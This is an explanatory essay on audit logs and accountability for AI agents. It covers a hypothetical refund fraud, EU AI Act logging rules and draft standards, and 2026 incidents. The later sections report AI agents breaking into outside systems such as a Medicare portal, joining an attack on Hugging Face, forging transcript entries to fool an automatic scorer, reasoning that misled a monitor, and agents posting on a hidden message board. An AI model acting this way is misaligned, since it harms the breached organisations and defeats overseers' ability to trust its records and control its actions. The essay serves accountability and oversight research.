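A customer asks for a $190 refund on a food mixer and attaches a photograph of a cracked bowl. The photograph comes from another shop's website. The retailer's agent sends it to an image-checking tool run by another company. The tool returns 0.62, its estimate of the chance that the photograph is original. The tool's manual tells users to treat scores below 0.8 as doubtful, but a developer at the retailer wrote code that displays "genuine" for any score above 0.5. The model proposes payment, approver 3 reads "genuine" and approves, and the payment service sends $190.

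| Party | Part in the refund | What the records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Sent a copied photograph | The request, and the $190 arriving |
| Retailer's developer | Turned 0.62 into "genuine" | The code change, its author and its date |
| Image-checking company | Scored the photograph | The image, the score and the tool's version |
| Model provider | Ran the model that proposed payment | The account, time and model version, and the text if the provider keeps it |
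| Approver 3 | Approved the payment | The name, the time and what the approver opened |
| Manager | Set the $100 threshold and the number of approvers | Possibly nothing, if the manager decided off the record |
| Payment service | Sent the money | The amount, time and card |

The table omits the agent because nobody can discipline a program, so the retailer has to answer for what it does. The harness's log still covers most of the links in the chain. An auditor can find the faulty line of code if the log holds both the score and the word on the approver's screen. If the score is missing, the image-checking company appears to have vouched for the photograph.

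Ojewale and colleagues point out that when several companies supply parts of an AI system, failures often arise where the parts join. That happened here. The tool gave a low score, the code did what its author intended, and the approver relied on what the screen showed, so each party could produce an accurate log in its own defence.

Nian and colleagues describe a different break, which occurs when one agent passes a task to a second and the second picks an outside tool while the task is running. The log records the second agent's call to the tool but omits who started the task and how the tool was chosen. If the retailer's agent had found the image checker in an online catalogue, an auditor using this log might waste days asking the purchasing department why it had hired the company that supplied it.

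The more hand-overs a chain has, the more likely it is to break. If a refund passes through five hand-overs, and each independently keeps the run's identifier 95% of the time, only 77% of refunds (0.95⁵) have a complete chain. Of 1,000 large refunds a day, about 226 would have at least one break.

Even with a complete chain, who bears the $190 still depends on the retailer's contract with the image-checking company, employment law, and whether anyone can recover money from the customer.

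### The name in the approval field

When the retailer looks into the $190, the easiest entry to find is "approved, approver 3". In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even for events they had little control over, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

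A death in Arizona partly fits this description. In 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. US accident investigators blamed both the operator, who had been looking at a phone, and Uber, which had assessed safety risks poorly and supervised its operators weakly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had been inattentive and so was not an innocent scapegoat, but was the only party at fault to receive a criminal penalty.

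Taking names out of the log would make things worse, because with an entry like "approved by refund workflow", the auditor would have nobody to interview and the retailer could blame the software. An expert in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026), commenting on an attack by OpenAI's agents that July, warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way for institutions to shift responsibility.

The retailer can keep the approver's name and record the circumstances next to it: what the screen displayed, how many cases were waiting, and who set the threshold. It can also use planted requests to test whether a colleague would have done better. If the other approvers approve 18 of 20 copied photographs labelled "genuine", replacing approver 3 would change little, and the label is the main problem. If they approve only two, the retailer has reason to ask approver 3 for an explanation.

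### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the European Union's 2024 AI Act set the main duties on logs. They apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

- Article 12 requires a system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor it in use.
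- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep the automatic logs under its control. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same six-month minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, again for logs under its control. It also requires the deployer to give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

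Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the six months.

The duty to support the people doing the oversight partly addresses Elish's concern. A deployer that gave its reviewers 14 seconds per case would have trouble arguing that it had supported them, regardless of whose name was in the log.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identities of those who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't expressly require a reviewer's name.

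Under Article 21 of the Act, an authority that gives its reasons can obtain the logs a provider controls. Article 86 entitles people seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation from the deployer, but not to the log itself. Providers and deployers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

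Almost none of this would help the mixer's seller or its customers, because ordinary refunds aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include AI that monitors and evaluates workers. If the retailer bought a tool to rate its approvers by speed and override rate, that tool would probably need logs under Article 12, even though the refund workflow would not.

These logging duties also don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Omnibus moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as certain hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028.

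According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 have to comply with the logging rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged, and never have to comply.

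### Two unfinished standards

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, defines traceability as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history". For Article 12, CEN adds the narrower requirement that the automatic logs let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

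This tests whether the product works as intended more than whether its decision was right. A hiring tool could reject a well-qualified applicant while working exactly as its maker sold it, and its log would still pass. The definition also doesn't mention the applicant among the log's readers.

The draft's retention rule is more demanding than the Act's six-month minimum. The provider has to work out what harm its system could do, and if any of that harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, if software that helps doctors read scans misses a slow-growing tumour that is found four years later, a log kept for only six months would no longer exist.

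To apply this rule, though, the provider has to predict how long an undiscovered harm will stay hidden. The rule also covers only harm to health or fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it could lead to such harm, so the loss of $190 on a mixer wouldn't qualify.

CEN's definition of an event also includes an expected change that doesn't occur, so a log can record that a duplicate check should have run but didn't.

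The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication was planned for 30 May 2027. Even after publication, following it would create a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU cited it in its Official Journal.

Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical basis for logging, and the European one connects that basis to the Act. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the German version as a final draft too.

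### What model providers keep

A company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model can't assume that the model's maker will keep the logs. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and deployer to keep logs, but only those under their control. The model's maker often has neither role.

Providers' usual retention periods can also be shorter than the Act's six-month minimum. OpenAI offers 30 days of searchable output logs. Anthropic's exported audit log covers 180 days, which is one to four days short of six months, depending on the starting date. A deployer that relied on that export for a high-risk system would need to copy it before the oldest entries expired.

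Some customers choose to have the provider keep none of their content. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic service that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Zero retention is good for privacy, but it probably removes a second copy that an auditor could have compared with the customer's own log.

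Recent incidents suggest that six months is too short for some investigations. In August 2026 Anthropic found that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence by then.

### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic found that incident by searching its transcripts, the step-by-step records of its models' test runs. The search began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking exercises.

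The first search used AI agents to save time and covered about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set from sessions with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and before METR had read anything. The missed transcripts contained the fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

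The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it missed no others. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The reviewer was also a Claude model reviewing other Claude models. In a separate test of monitors that read a model's reasoning, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the model was in a simulation, so the monitor missed that incident.

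Anthropic also changed its mind about what the records meant. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By 9 September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

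Readers of the July report could not have corrected this, because the interpretation rested on transcripts that only Anthropic and a few others could read. The four incidents involved seven runs. In September the company published the transcript of one, the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can now dispute Anthropic's reading of it. For the other six, they depend on Anthropic or on METR, which had an agreement for an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts and staff.

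On 4 August, UK AISI reported the incident from its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). UK AISI was in a stronger position in this case because the discovery didn't depend on a search by Anthropic.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's best-documented delay involved a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

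| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing billions of runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
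| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister complained this took "way too long". The government caused some of the later delay, since the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

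In the email, OpenAI wrote that its review had "found no evidence" that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The reliability of that finding depends on how complete OpenAI's log was and how well its staff searched it. Services Australia could judge neither from the email, though OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The iTnews headline *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* conflicts with OpenAI's statement.

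By late September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, according to *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026). Martin's publication therefore examined archived copies of the portal's code. The code sent anyone using the statistics service to a guest entrance that needed no password, so the agent may simply have followed the site's directions.

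The archive shows that the portal was open, but not what the agent did there. In its own email, OpenAI describes the model making the server carry out instructions and reading parts of internal program files, which sounds like more than ordinary guest use. The agency later confirmed a vulnerability, which also supports the official account. Without the agent's log or the portal's server log, an outsider can't tell which commands the agent sent.

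Other outsiders found traces of agent activity in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses and that OpenAI didn't control. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to hack three public data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and links at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents. The Medicare agent had also tried the institute's data before it turned to the portal. But the scans date from 20 and 21 June, after the Medicare breach, so they probably record other attempts.

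*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, reports about 18,000 posts by agents on a small German wiki. collusion.wiki believes OpenAI had discovered the activity and said nothing. Records like these can prove activity that a company hasn't disclosed, but they can't show how much else happened, because agents leave public traces only on sites that keep and publish them.

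### Access by invitation

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside review of OpenAI's records followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another.

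OpenAI had planned to give the investigators two days. It invited them back once to clarify how it had assembled the data, and again to provide a more complete set after they pointed out gaps. A small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read much of them, though they describe the agents as often unreliable.

The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran, because they wrongly believed an automatic scorer would read it. METR found false entries of this kind, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and an outside anchor would not have exposed them.

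METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it let METR quote at most 30 snippets of the agents' reasoning directly. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions. An auditor who needs a company's goodwill to be invited back is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of access.

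The terms of such access vary. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't remove anything. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported much wider access that October.

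Wider access didn't let the public read more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research and not the security incidents, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't assess it.

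METR can publish an unwelcome finding, but it can't fine a company or order it to produce a transcript. Governments don't always have such powers either. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* quotes plans in which Services Australia acknowledged it had no legal authority to make outside companies share information about breaches affecting credentials it had issued. The federal auditor has recommended a law requiring companies to tell the agency about breaches involving Medicare or welfare identifiers. That law might not have covered the June breach, since OpenAI says it found no evidence that its agent accessed personal information.
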